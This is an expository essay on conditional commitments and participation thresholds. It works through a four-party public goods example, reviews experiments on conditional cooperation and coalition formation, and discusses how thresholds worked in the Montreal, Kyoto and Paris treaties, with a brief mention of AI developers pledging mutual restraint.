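# Conditional commitments that take effect only if others reciprocate

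## What a conditional commitment is and when it can help

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if other parties do something specified in the promise, or commit to doing it. For example, a donor promises a hospital a sum if the town raises the same amount, a country promises deeper emissions cuts if its trading partners cut theirs, or a company offers to hold back a product if its competitors hold back theirs. Meeting the condition is called reciprocation. Governments have written such conditions into environmental treaties since the 1980s, and AI companies or states willing to limit AI development if their rivals did too could make the same kind of commitment.

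A usable conditional commitment has four parts. The first is the condition, which states who must do what, and by when. The second is what the promiser will do if the condition is met. The third is a way of checking whether it has been met, including what evidence counts and which person or body judges it. The fourth is an exit clause, which sets out what happens if the others reciprocate at first but later stop.

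Drafters tend to focus on the promised act, but conditional commitments usually fail because of problems with the condition, the check on whether it has been met, or the way out. If a government promises to act "if others make comparable efforts" but sets no check, it can decide afterwards, as suits it, whether the efforts were comparable. A promise with no way out would oblige a party to keep acting after everyone else had stopped, so a cautious party will refuse to make it.

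The condition can be that others have acted or that they have committed to act. If four parties each promise to act once the other three have acted, all four can keep their promises without anyone ever acting. Either someone must go first without a condition, or the condition must be that the others have signed the same promise, so that all the promises take effect at the same time.

### Danger thresholds, threats and forecasts

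A conditional commitment depends on what other parties do, so not every promise with an "if" is one. For example, an AI company may promise to stop training a model if tests show that it has dangerous abilities. Competitors can't trigger that condition by cooperating, so the promise may be valuable but gives them no reason to act. Some pledges combine both kinds of condition, such as a pledge to stop at the danger threshold unless a competitor has already passed it. Anyone judging such a pledge has to distinguish the condition about the model from the condition about competitors.

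A threat to punish also gives others a reason to act, but it works differently from a conditional promise. If others fail to act, a party that made a conditional promise withholds only its own contribution, whereas a party that made a threat imposes a harm, such as a tariff. A threat burdens the party that made it only if it fails, because that party must then use its own resources to punish. A conditional promise becomes a burden when it works, because the promiser must then contribute even though it could benefit from what the others have done without contributing. Parties can combine the two. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, reports that people who cooperate conditionally can often keep contributions high by paying to punish those who give nothing.

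"We would probably slow down if the others did" is a forecast of the speaker's own behavior. It is informative and may open a negotiation, but the speaker breaks no promise by doing something else. A fair test of a commitment is whether an outsider could later identify an act as a breach.

### Free riding and assurance: a four-party example

Suppose four parties hold 10 units each. Each can keep its units or give some of them to a common project, and every unit given returns 0.4 units to each of the four, whoever gave it. A party that gives *g* units ends with

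10 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four give).

The project is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone in the group whether or not they contributed. Each unit given returns 0.4 to each of the four parties, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group receives 1.6 in total. If nobody gives, each party has 10 units. If all give everything, each has 16. If one gives nothing while the other three give everything, it has 22 (the 10 it kept plus 12 from the project) and the others have 12 each.

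Free riding means benefiting from the project while leaving others to contribute to it. Here, a party does better by free riding whatever the others do. The left half of the table below shows the results for a party that must either give everything or keep everything. In every row, the party ends up with 6 more if it keeps everything.

| Others who give everything | Public good: give | Public good: keep | Assurance: give | Assurance: keep |
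|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 10 |

The right half differs only in that the project returns nothing unless all 40 units come in, like a sea wall that is useless with a gap in it. If they all come in, each party still gets 0.4 per unit. Free riding no longer benefits a party, because by holding out it loses its own return too. A party does best by giving if it expects the other three to give, and by keeping its units if it doubts them, since it would end with nothing if it gave and any of them did not. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would give if it were sure of the others but holds back because it is not. Modest doubts are enough to cause this. A party that cares only about its average result should give if it puts the chance that all three others will give above 10/16, or 62.5 per cent.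 If it judges the three separately and thinks their choices are independent, it needs to be more than 85 per cent sure of each.

A conditional promise deals with this easily. A party that says "I will give my 10 if the other three give theirs" keeps its 10 if any of the others doesn't give, and ends up with 16 if everyone gives. Once the others have given, it earns 6 more by keeping its word than by breaking it, so nobody has to enforce the promise. The parties only need to state their promises clearly and count the contributions reliably.

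The same promise achieves much less in the public goods game. If the other three contribute, the promiser gets 16 by keeping its promise and 22 by breaking it. The others can work this out, so the promise alone gives them no reason to contribute. To be effective, it must be binding, meaning that breaking it is either impossible or carries a penalty larger than the 6 units the promiser would gain. A deposit or an enforceable contract could achieve this.

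Suppose the four parties can sign a binding promise that takes effect only when all of them have signed. A party that signs ends with 16 if the others also sign, and with 10 if anyone refuses and the project lapses. A party that refuses ends with 10. Signing therefore never leaves a party worse off than refusing, and no party can get 22 by refusing, because one refusal releases everyone. This depends on requiring all four signatures. If three are enough, the fourth party can stay out and get 22 while the signers get 12 each. The participation threshold, the number of parties that must join before an agreement binds any of them, therefore matters a great deal.

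The payoffs also limit when such promises can help. If each unit given returned more than 1 to its giver, every party would give anyway, and conditions could only cause delay. If each unit returned less than 0.25 to each of the four parties, all four would end with less than their original 10 even if everyone gave everything. With *n* parties, the dilemma exists when the return to each is between 1/*n* and 1.

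Real parties seldom know their payoffs this well, and they may disagree about which game they are in. Mistaking free riding for an assurance problem is worse than the reverse mistake. A party that gives its 10 units first, believing that the others only need reassurance, ends with 4 if the other three all free ride.

### How many people reciprocate when nothing binds them

These calculations assume that each party cares only about its own units, but many people evidently care about more than that. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, play the public goods game. As above, the groups had four members and the return was 0.4, but each student had 20 tokens instead of 10.

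Each student chose a plain contribution and also filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three group members might give, entering how much they would give in response. A die roll then selected one member of each group, and the experimenters applied that member's table to the plain contributions of the other three, so any row could cost real money. The students played once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation by giving. A student who cared only about money would have entered 0 in every row.

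Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, did exactly that. Twenty-two, half of the sample, were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Six (14 per cent) stayed close to the others' average up to 10 tokens and then gave steadily less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these types. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, and fewer than 12 per cent of their entries exceeded what the others had given.

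Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively use this to explain why contributions fall when groups play the game repeatedly. Suppose one party in the four-party example is a free rider and the other three each give exactly what the others averaged in the previous round. The three start at 10 and see an average of 6.7. They then give 6.7 and see 4.4, and their contributions keep falling towards zero, although none of them wants to exploit anyone. Shading makes contributions fall faster. If a drafter ties parties' responses to a group average, a single persistent free rider would cause the same decline.

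The basic pattern has held up in replications. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 of them, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common type, free riding was frequent, and unconditional generosity was very rare. The shares vary by country. *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?* (Morone and Temerario, 2016) cites an earlier comparison that found 81 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators in the United States, 44 per cent in Austria and 42 per cent in Japan.

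It is less clear what drives the behaviour. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) had 191 students in Prague fill in four versions of the contribution table, each removing one possible motive. Students got back 0.75 of each token they gave, which makes giving cheap and free riders scarcer. The slope in the next table is how many more tokens students gave, on average, when the number they were responding to rose by one.

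| What students responded to | Motives that could still operate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| What the other members chose to give | Returning a kindness, conformity, dislike of unequal payoffs, confusion | 0.495 |
| Outsiders' choices, which set what the other members gave | Conformity, dislike of unequal payoffs, confusion | 0.492 |
| Amounts that a computer drew at random for the other members | Dislike of unequal payoffs, confusion | 0.440 |
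| Random numbers with no link to anyone's contribution | Confusion, or anchoring on whatever number is in view | 0.322 |

Almost two thirds of the response remained when the numbers were meaningless. Dislike of unequal payoffs accounted for nearly a quarter of the response, conformity for a tenth and returning a kindness for about half of one per cent. Katuščák and Miklánek suspected that their instructions were unclear, so they reran the two extreme versions with clearer ones and 60 new students in each. The share that remained with meaningless numbers fell to 59 per cent, and to 45 per cent among students who made no mistakes in a quiz. This breakdown assumes that the effects of the motives add up, which may not be true.

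Other researchers doubt that confusion matters so much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argue that social preferences play the crucial role when people play with other people. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that in one of those experiments 74 per cent of participants, after passing a quiz, still failed a question about whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others give. It does not, because giving nothing always earns the player most. However, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which telling some participants which choices maximise their own income and the group's made no detectable difference to what they gave.

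The Prague figures are probably the best guide for now, since they still show an effect after allowing generously for confusion. Most of that effect is a reluctance to end up better off than people who paid. If it carries over to negotiations at all, it is a reason to set conditions that let each party see that the burdens are equal, but little reason to make goodwill gestures in the hope of gratitude.

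### What does not carry over to states and companies

Willingness to reciprocate depends on the stakes, which in Zurich were about $21 per person. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reports results from eight two-person games in which one player moves first and the other responds. The share of people who cooperated if and only if the first player had done so ranged from 27 to 48 per cent across the games, and more than 70 per cent of participants changed their strategy at least once. They reciprocated less when they could earn more by betraying the first player, but more when betrayal would do that player greater harm. A company that keeps going while its competitors pause might gain a great deal and also harm them greatly, so the two effects would work in opposite directions, and games for small sums cannot show which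 would be stronger. It would certainly be a mistake to assume that half of any particular set of rivals are conditional cooperators.

States and companies also decide as groups. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude from a review of experiments that groups follow standard game-theoretic predictions more often than individuals do, which in the four-party example means giving nothing. The evidence from public goods games is more mixed. When Morone and Temerario repeated the Zurich design with 32 pairs of students deciding jointly, 34 per cent of the pairs were conditional cooperators and 19 per cent were free riders, and no pair exactly matched the others' contributions. *Teams Punish Less* (2013) reports that teams gave more than individuals in a game that allowed punishment. However, two or three students at a screen decide under very different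 conditions from a board that answers to shareholders or a government whose successor may not share its views.

The laboratory also provides much of what someone drafting a conditional commitment would have to build. The players start with equal holdings and respond to an exact figure for what the others gave, and the experimenter enforces every entry in the table, so no student can back out after the others have paid. The other three members did not see the table before they chose. The Zurich design therefore measures how willing people are to reciprocate, but does not test whether announcing a conditional promise leads anyone else to act.

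States and companies have an advantage that the Zurich design deliberately excluded, because they deal with one another for years under their own names. The prospect of losing later cooperation can make even a purely selfish party keep a promise that it would break in a single anonymous round.

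## How many must join: theory and experiments on participation thresholds

A participation threshold changes what a party gets by refusing to join. The table shows the results in the four-party example when each party either gives or keeps all 10 of its units.

| Parties that give | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
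| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

Suppose there is no threshold. Each party decides whether to join, and the members then decide together whether to give. Two members would not give, because each would end with 8 instead of 10, but three would, because each would end with 12. Each of the three is a pivotal party, meaning that its choice to join decides whether the group is large enough to act. If one left, the other two would not give, and it would end with 10 instead of 12. The fourth party gets 22 by staying out and would get only 16 by joining, so a group of three forms and the fourth free rides.

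A clause requiring all four to join removes that free ride, because one refusal releases everyone and costs the refuser 6.

A binding threshold of two would be worse than no threshold. If one party has signed, a second signature obliges both to give and leaves them with 8 each. If two others have signed, a third party gets 12 by signing and 18 by staying out. No party gains by signing, so the agreement probably never takes effect. A drafter therefore needs to know the size of the smallest group that gains by acting alone. In this game that size is three, the first whole number above 2.5, which is 1 divided by the return to each party (0.4).

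### If one party refuses anyway

The clause requiring all four to sign works only if the parties believe it will be kept. Suppose three have signed and the fourth refuses. Under the clause the three keep their 10 units each, but if they rewrite it to require only three, they end with 12 each. The fourth party can work this out beforehand. If it refuses, it gets 22 if the others rewrite the clause and 10 if they don't, compared with 16 for signing, so refusing is better on average if it thinks the chance of a rewrite is above 50 per cent. A court can enforce the contract, but it can't stop the three from agreeing to replace it with a new one.

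A threat to do nothing if too few countries join will not be credible in the vast majority of cases, according to *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of the third assessment report by the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research. Treaties also usually end up with more members than they require. A country that joins after the threshold is met could not have stopped the treaty by refusing, so the threshold can't be its reason for joining. The IPCC suggests that the threshold may do more to coordinate countries than to give them an incentive to join.

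In an assurance problem, the parties need only to coordinate. The objection does not apply, because three parties do not want to go ahead without the fourth.

Free riding is a harder problem. Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models of treaties that no outside authority enforces, one of them a repeated game that allows for renegotiation. In both, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows the reason most clearly, using a game of the same form as the four-party example. Full cooperation lasts only if, after one party leaves, the others would rather stop cooperating than continue.

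Suppose the project returned 0.3 to each party instead of 0.4. If the fourth member left, the other three would stop cooperating, because continuing would leave them with 9 each instead of 10. The fourth therefore stays and gets 12, but each member gains only 2 from full cooperation. At 0.4 each would gain 6, but the fourth leaves because the other three would continue without it. Barrett proves in general that the more countries can sustain full cooperation on a problem, the smaller the total gain from it. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may be sustainable among 200 countries or fail with only three.

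Repeated dealings do not solve this problem for large groups. A threat to stop cooperating deters a party only if the others would want to carry it out. When many parties stop cooperating to punish one, they lose the benefits of one another's cooperation, and this loss grows with their number. Beyond some point they would rather overlook the offence. Barrett also finds that a threat strong enough to keep a party from leaving is usually strong enough to keep it from cheating, because cheating can harm the others no more than leaving would.

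Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, gives a reason to take high thresholds more seriously. In many earlier models, only a very small group would keep cooperating after a breakdown, so a refuser would have little to free ride on. Suppose ten parties play the game with the original return of 0.4. If all give, each ends with 40. A party that refuses gets 46 if the other nine carry on, but those nine are also tempted to leave. If the group shrinks to the three who would lose by leaving, the refuser gets only 22. The renegotiation objection therefore matters most when a refuser can count on nearly everyone else to carry on.

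### Why parties would agree to a threshold

In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2003, final version 2009), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice ask why countries that expect to free ride would accept a threshold. In their three-stage game, the countries agree on the threshold, then each decides whether to sign, and then they set their policies. They find that a binding threshold can sustain a coalition of some but not all of the countries.

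At the first stage of the four-party example, a party that doesn't yet know its role should expect an average of 14.5 under a threshold of three (a 3/4 chance of 12 and a 1/4 chance of 22). A threshold of four gives it 16, so it votes for four. A party that is already sure of staying out prefers three, which gives it 22, but would still accept four over no agreement. Negotiators should therefore settle the threshold early, before the parties know who will be able to stay out.

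The effect of a threshold also depends on how much the agreement demands. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) models a treaty as a minimum effort and a ratification threshold. Countries that ratify are bound to the minimum only if enough others ratify too. If the minimum is modest, large coalitions can form, and the threshold determines their size. Countries outside the coalition respond by doing less. With one choice of numbers in this model, four countries would each cut pollution by 20 units without a treaty. If three of them commit to 22, the fourth drops to 17, which offsets half of their extra effort, and the total rises from 80 to 83. The total rises in this model whatever numbers are chosen.

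### When some parties may never join

A high threshold brings in more parties if it succeeds, but a single refusal is more likely to defeat it. In Kohnz's model, countries benefit either a little or a lot from polluting, and each knows only its own type when it decides whether to ratify. If even the countries that benefit a lot would be better off if nobody polluted, the best threshold is 100 per cent. If those countries would never be better off, the best threshold is the lowest one that still gives the countries that benefit a little a reason to ratify.

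The four-party example shows why that lowest number matters. Suppose some parties would refuse on any terms, and the willing ones must decide without knowing how many others are willing. Under a threshold of three, a willing party gains 2 by signing if exactly two others sign, because the agreement needs its signature to take effect. It loses 6 by signing if all three others sign, because it could have free-ridden. If all the other willing parties sign, and each party's willingness is independent of the rest, signing is worthwhile only if each is more likely to be unwilling than willing.

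If each party has a 40 per cent chance of being willing, a threshold of three is met 18 per cent of the time and a threshold of four less than 3 per cent. At 90 per cent, willing parties have good reason to hold out under a threshold of three but none under a threshold of four, which is met 66 per cent of the time. Kohnz likewise finds that the best threshold rises with the share of countries likely to be willing. If some countries will never join and the rest ratify one after another, as they do in practice, early decisions reveal who is willing, and some willing countries then hold back.

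Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, simulated the problem with a continuous range of countries instead of two types. They found that the best threshold changes fairly little with circumstances and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. According to Kohnz, the best threshold in their model, as a share of all countries, still depends on how benefits vary between countries. Copying a percentage from another treaty is therefore risky unless benefits vary in a similar way among its parties.

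### Counting heads or counting shares

When parties differ in size, a threshold based on headcount can be met without the largest one. Suppose one party in the example is twice as large, so it holds 20 units and receives 0.8 for every unit given, while the other three still hold 10 and receive 0.4. The three small parties can meet a threshold of three on their own. They then end with 12 each, while the large party free rides and ends with 44, more than the 40 it would get if everyone gave.

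If the agreement instead takes effect only when its signers hold at least 80 per cent of all units, the large party becomes pivotal, because the three small parties together hold only 60 per cent. The large party ends with 32 if it joins two small ones and with 20 if it refuses. If it joins them, the project receives 40 units instead of 30, although one small party can still stay out.

The weighted share also gives the large party a veto, which it can use to demand better terms. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, show that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may negotiate a threshold that lets it free ride. Treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol have required both a minimum number of parties and a minimum weighted share.

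### What groups did when they chose their own threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round the group voted on how many had to join, and the number with the most votes won. Everyone could see the others' intended votes. Each person then chose whether to join, knowing how many others had joined, declined or not yet decided. If enough people joined, each joiner gave up 10, and each contribution returned an average of 4.5 to everyone in the group.

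In half of the groups, all six contributions brought this return, so the group earned most if everyone joined. In the other half, only the first three contributions did, so the group earned most if three joined and three stayed out. With three joiners, those who joined had an average of 13.5 each and those who stayed out had 23.5, while everyone had 10 if no coalition formed.

| | All six useful | Only three useful |
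|---|---|---|
| Votes for the most efficient threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Rounds in which enough people then joined | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with a coalition under any threshold | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Total earnings overstate how much the groups that needed only three members to join gained, because these groups would have earned 54 per cent of the maximum by doing nothing, compared with 37 per cent for groups that needed everyone. Measured from these starting points, groups that needed everyone captured about 80 per cent of the possible gain, and groups that needed only three captured about a third.

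Coordination problems can't explain most of the failures, since people could see when their own choice was decisive. In 29 of the 31 rounds in which a three-member threshold failed, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for a threshold of three or more, and in 18 of them for exactly three. These people took a payoff of 10 instead of about 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than free riders. In the standard model of this dislike, a person's satisfaction falls by some multiple of the others' average lead. If the coalition forms, three of the other five players earn 10 more than a member does, an average lead of 6 across the five, so blocking is worthwhile for anyone whose multiple exceeds about 0.58. Such people might still vote for a threshold of three, hoping that others would join.

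Because the groups stayed together, some people may instead have blocked coalitions to teach the others not to rely on them. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because participants still often blocked profitable coalitions on purpose when the three economists later ran a version that never repeated the same group. McEvoy's *Not It*, which reports another experiment, found that people rushed to opt out more when free riding was more profitable, so a threshold below full membership can start a race to decline first.

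### Do the others go ahead without the last party?

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, come closest to testing the renegotiation objection. Their main game had four players with 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Players first said whether they would bind themselves to give everything. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous yes.

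When exactly three players volunteered, each would have earned about 23 points instead of 20 by going ahead. They did so in only 15 of 65 cases (23 per cent), well below the roughly 50 per cent at which a player would gain by refusing to join. Of the 95 agreements that formed in this game, 79 included all four players. The players usually rejected smaller groups, although Kosfeld and colleagues point out that a threat to do so would hardly have been believable from selfish players.

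The unanimity rule probably explains part of this. If the three volunteers voted independently, a success rate of 23 per cent implies that about 61 per cent of volunteers voted to go ahead. Most may have been willing to carry on without the fourth person, but a minority could veto this. Willing states can sign a new agreement without such a minority, so the threat not to go ahead is likely to be weaker among states.

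These players captured 51 per cent of the possible gain, against about 80 per cent for McEvoy's groups that needed everyone to join. This is evidence for fixing the threshold before anyone decides whether to join, although the experiments also differed in group size, in the return and in how much people saw of one another's choices. Players also improved with practice. When all four volunteered, they reached agreement only about half of the time in the first ten rounds, but 94 per cent of the time in the last five. Treaty negotiators rarely get 20 attempts, and *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a 2020 survey of such experiments, lists a lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers to success.

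In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) ran a similar game with groups of four, eight and twelve, and the larger groups did much worse. They adjusted the return so that an agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable at every size.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreements that took effect | 41% | 15% | 11% |
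| Proposals in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

People's preferences hardly changed with group size. At every size, about a fifth of volunteers always voted against agreements that left a few people out, but a larger group is more likely to contain at least one of them. Rejecting such an agreement also put less pressure on those who had stayed out when the group was larger, with 28 per cent of them volunteering in the next round, against 45 per cent in groups of four. Detemple and Kosfeld suggest looking for ways to help volunteers agree to tolerate one or a few outsiders.

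### Setting the number

In a small group where every party would gain from full participation, the threshold should require everyone to join. If some parties would refuse on any terms, the drafter should leave them out of the count and require all the others, provided the others would still gain by acting without them. In a larger group it makes sense to allow for a few unexpected refusals, but a willing party may try to free ride by using one of them. The threshold should never fall below the smallest group that gains by acting alone. If the parties differ greatly in size, the drafter should also require a weighted share that can't be reached without the largest willing party.

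The drafter should then ask what the signers would do if they ended up one short. If they would rather stop, the threshold is self-enforcing. If they would rather go ahead, they need to make the threshold hard to lower, such as by giving every signer a veto over any reduction and removing the gain from signing a replacement agreement. Without such safeguards, the drafter should expect some parties to stay out, betting that the others will go ahead without them.

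A threshold is probably too low if parties hurry to announce that they will stay out, or if a large party argues for a lower number without saying whether it will join. If signatures stop coming even though everyone supports the aim, the smallest group that meets the threshold may stand to lose by acting.

If the threshold is too high, problems tend to come from the last few parties needed to meet it. A party with well-known reasons to refuse may hold a veto, or a pivotal party may demand unrelated concessions. Once the other signers start discussing how to proceed without that party, the threshold has already lost most of its force.

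## How participation thresholds worked in the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris treaties

The Montreal, Kyoto and Paris treaties each required ratification by a minimum number of parties representing a minimum weighted share. Once ratifications met both conditions, the treaty entered into force and became legally binding on the parties that had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead names the states that must all ratify it.

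| Treaty | Adopted | Parties required | Weighted share required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | 55 | 55% of the industrialised parties' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 16 February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | 55 | An estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 4 November 2016 |
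| Test-ban treaty | September 1996 | 44 named states | None | Not in force |

### Montreal: a threshold backed by trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that both the protocol and its parent convention had enough ratifications by then. If the parties met these conditions later, the protocol would start 90 days afterward. Kyoto and Paris had no fixed date, so nobody could know in advance when, or whether, they would start.

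The parties met Montreal's deadline easily, with 29 countries and the European Community having joined. The first limit, a freeze at 1986 levels, applied from the seventh month after entry into force, according to the treaty text published in the British government's treaty series (FCDO, 1990).

The United States and the European Community each accounted for a little under a third of world consumption. Neither could block the treaty alone, but if either had refused, almost everyone else would have had to ratify for it to take effect. Each could therefore ratify knowing that its main rival in the chemicals trade would very probably face the same limits. The threshold served mostly to reassure, because the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the protocol's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs, so the largest user had little reason to free ride.

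The threshold stopped mattering once the Montreal Protocol was in force, but every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The restrictions on trade with non-parties and the money offered to poorer members are more likely reasons. Article 4 obliged parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force, and provided for a later ban on products containing them. A 1990 amendment banned exports of the original chemicals to non-parties from 1993. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so staying out of the treaty did not by itself bring a penalty.

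These rules removed two advantages of staying out. A country outside the treaty could no longer expect to attract CFC production and sell the output to members. If it relied on imports, it risked losing its supply, because most of the large producers were members.

The four-party example shows how this changes the choice to join. Suppose that each pair of parties trades, that the trade is worth 3 units to each of the two, and that members stop trading with non-members. The payoffs below account for any trade a party loses.

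| Others who have joined | Join, no restrictions | Stay out, no restrictions | Join, with restrictions | Stay out, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 13 |

With the restrictions, a party gains 3 by joining if the other three have joined, but it still loses by joining if any of them has not. This turns the free-riding problem into an assurance problem, so a clause requiring all four to join lets each party sign without risking a payoff of −5. The restrictions then keep the members in, because leaving would reduce a party's payoff from 16 to 13.

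The restrictions need the threshold too. Without one, they would punish the first members most, since those members would lose trade with everyone else.

The historical evidence can't show how much of the later growth in membership came from the trade restrictions. The IPCC reports that observers widely cite them as a major factor, along with funds that only developing countries inside the treaty could receive. The parties agreed to create the fund in 1990, and China and India, which had both pressed for the money, joined in 1991 and 1992. The money and the prospect of tighter trade rules therefore arrived at nearly the same time. The trade restrictions were also unusually practical, because few countries made the chemicals, and customs officers could identify them. The parties considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, and decided that it wasn't feasible.

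### Kyoto: how Russia became pivotal

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits for industrialised countries, most of which are listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention. It could take effect only after 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The 1990 figures came from a table attached to the conference report.

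Secondary sources often misstate the base for the Kyoto emissions threshold. Kohnz, for example, gives it as total emissions in 1990, which hides the reason for Russia's leverage. The Annex I total was 13.7 billion tonnes, so the threshold required parties with about 7.6 billion, only a third of the world's fossil carbon dioxide that year. The United States held 36.1 per cent of the Annex I total and Russia 17.4 per cent, so the other countries could not meet the threshold without one of them. On a world base, the two shares would have been roughly 22 and 11 per cent, and the other countries could have met the threshold without either.

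No single country could block Kyoto when governments adopted it, because that would have taken more than 45 per cent of the emissions counted towards the treaty's threshold. Even the United States and Japan together fell just short. In March 2001 the Bush administration announced it would not ratify, and in 2002 Australia also refused.

| Annex I parties that ratify | Share of the base | Margin over 55% |
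|---|---|---|
| All | 100.0% | +45.0 |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | +8.9 |
| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8% | +6.8 |
| All except the United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | −1.8 |
| All except the United States, Australia and Russia | 44.4% | −10.6 |

The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol used up four-fifths of the share of emissions that could stay outside the treaty without blocking it. The treaty then could not enter into force without both Russia and the European Union, whose 15 members accounted for 24.2 per cent of the emissions counted. Australia's refusal made Japan's ratification necessary too. By the end of 2002, more than 55 countries had ratified, including the EU members, Japan and Canada, so entry into force depended on Russia.

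The first of Russia's two main concessions concerned forests. Kyoto let countries count some of the carbon absorbed by managed forests towards their targets, up to a cap. In July 2001 negotiators in Bonn set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that November in Marrakesh they raised it to 33 million. The increase is equivalent to about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

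The second concerned trade. In May 2004 the EU concluded its bilateral talks on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the EU's willingness to compromise would help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified the treaty that autumn, and it entered into force 90 days after Russia deposited its ratification.

The forest concession probably made little difference to actual emissions, because Russia already had far more allowance than it needed. Its target was its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, leaving a surplus of very roughly 800 million tonnes a year. By comparison, the cuts accepted by the other remaining Annex I parties come to about 440 million tonnes a year, if their percentage targets are applied to their 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the forest concession equals about an eighth of that.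 The surplus did threaten the treaty, since other countries could buy surplus allowances instead of cutting their own emissions. But negotiators had granted it in 1997, when Russia was not yet pivotal, so it was a flaw in the original targets and not a concession made to secure Russia's ratification.

Concessions to other parties may have done more direct harm. In Bonn, Japan obtained a forest allowance that could cover about two-thirds of its promised 6 per cent cut. Unlike Russia, Japan had no surplus allowances, so each tonne of forest credit could replace a tonne of cuts. The delay also did harm, because the treaty took more than seven years to enter into force, leaving governments less than three years of legal certainty before the limits began in 2008.

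A threshold based on the number of parties can also cause delay. Amendments to the Kyoto Protocol need acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, whatever their emissions. In 2012 the parties adopted an amendment setting a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Most of the parties whose acceptance it needed had no limits under it, so they had little reason to hurry.

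### Paris: a threshold on promises that each party writes itself

Paris kept the 55 percent threshold but measured it against the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. Article 21 defines world emissions as the latest figures that countries had reported by the date of adoption. These figures came from different years. In its official table of shares, the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, used 2005 data for China, 2000 data for India and 2013 data for the United States, and warned that the total is not an accurate estimate of world emissions. The inaccuracy matters less for a threshold, because countries needed a number that nobody could dispute later, and this one was fixed before anyone ratified.

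China accounted for 20.09 per cent of the emissions counted under the Paris Agreement, the United States for 17.89, the EU for 12.08 and Russia for 7.53. Blocking the agreement took at least three parties, and the only groups of three that could do it were China and the United States with either the EU or Russia. China and the United States removed most of the uncertainty by joining on the same day in September 2016. The remaining ratifications needed arrived by 5 October, less than ten months after adoption, and Patricia Espinosa, then the UN's climate chief, called the speed unprecedented in recent experience, as UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016) reports.

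That speed came partly from how little ratification required of a country. Under Article 4, each party must prepare and submit a contribution that it "intends to achieve", take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and submit a new one every five years. The agreement says each contribution will go further than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, but the party decides what that means. Its legal duties are mainly procedural, so it can meet them with a weak target.

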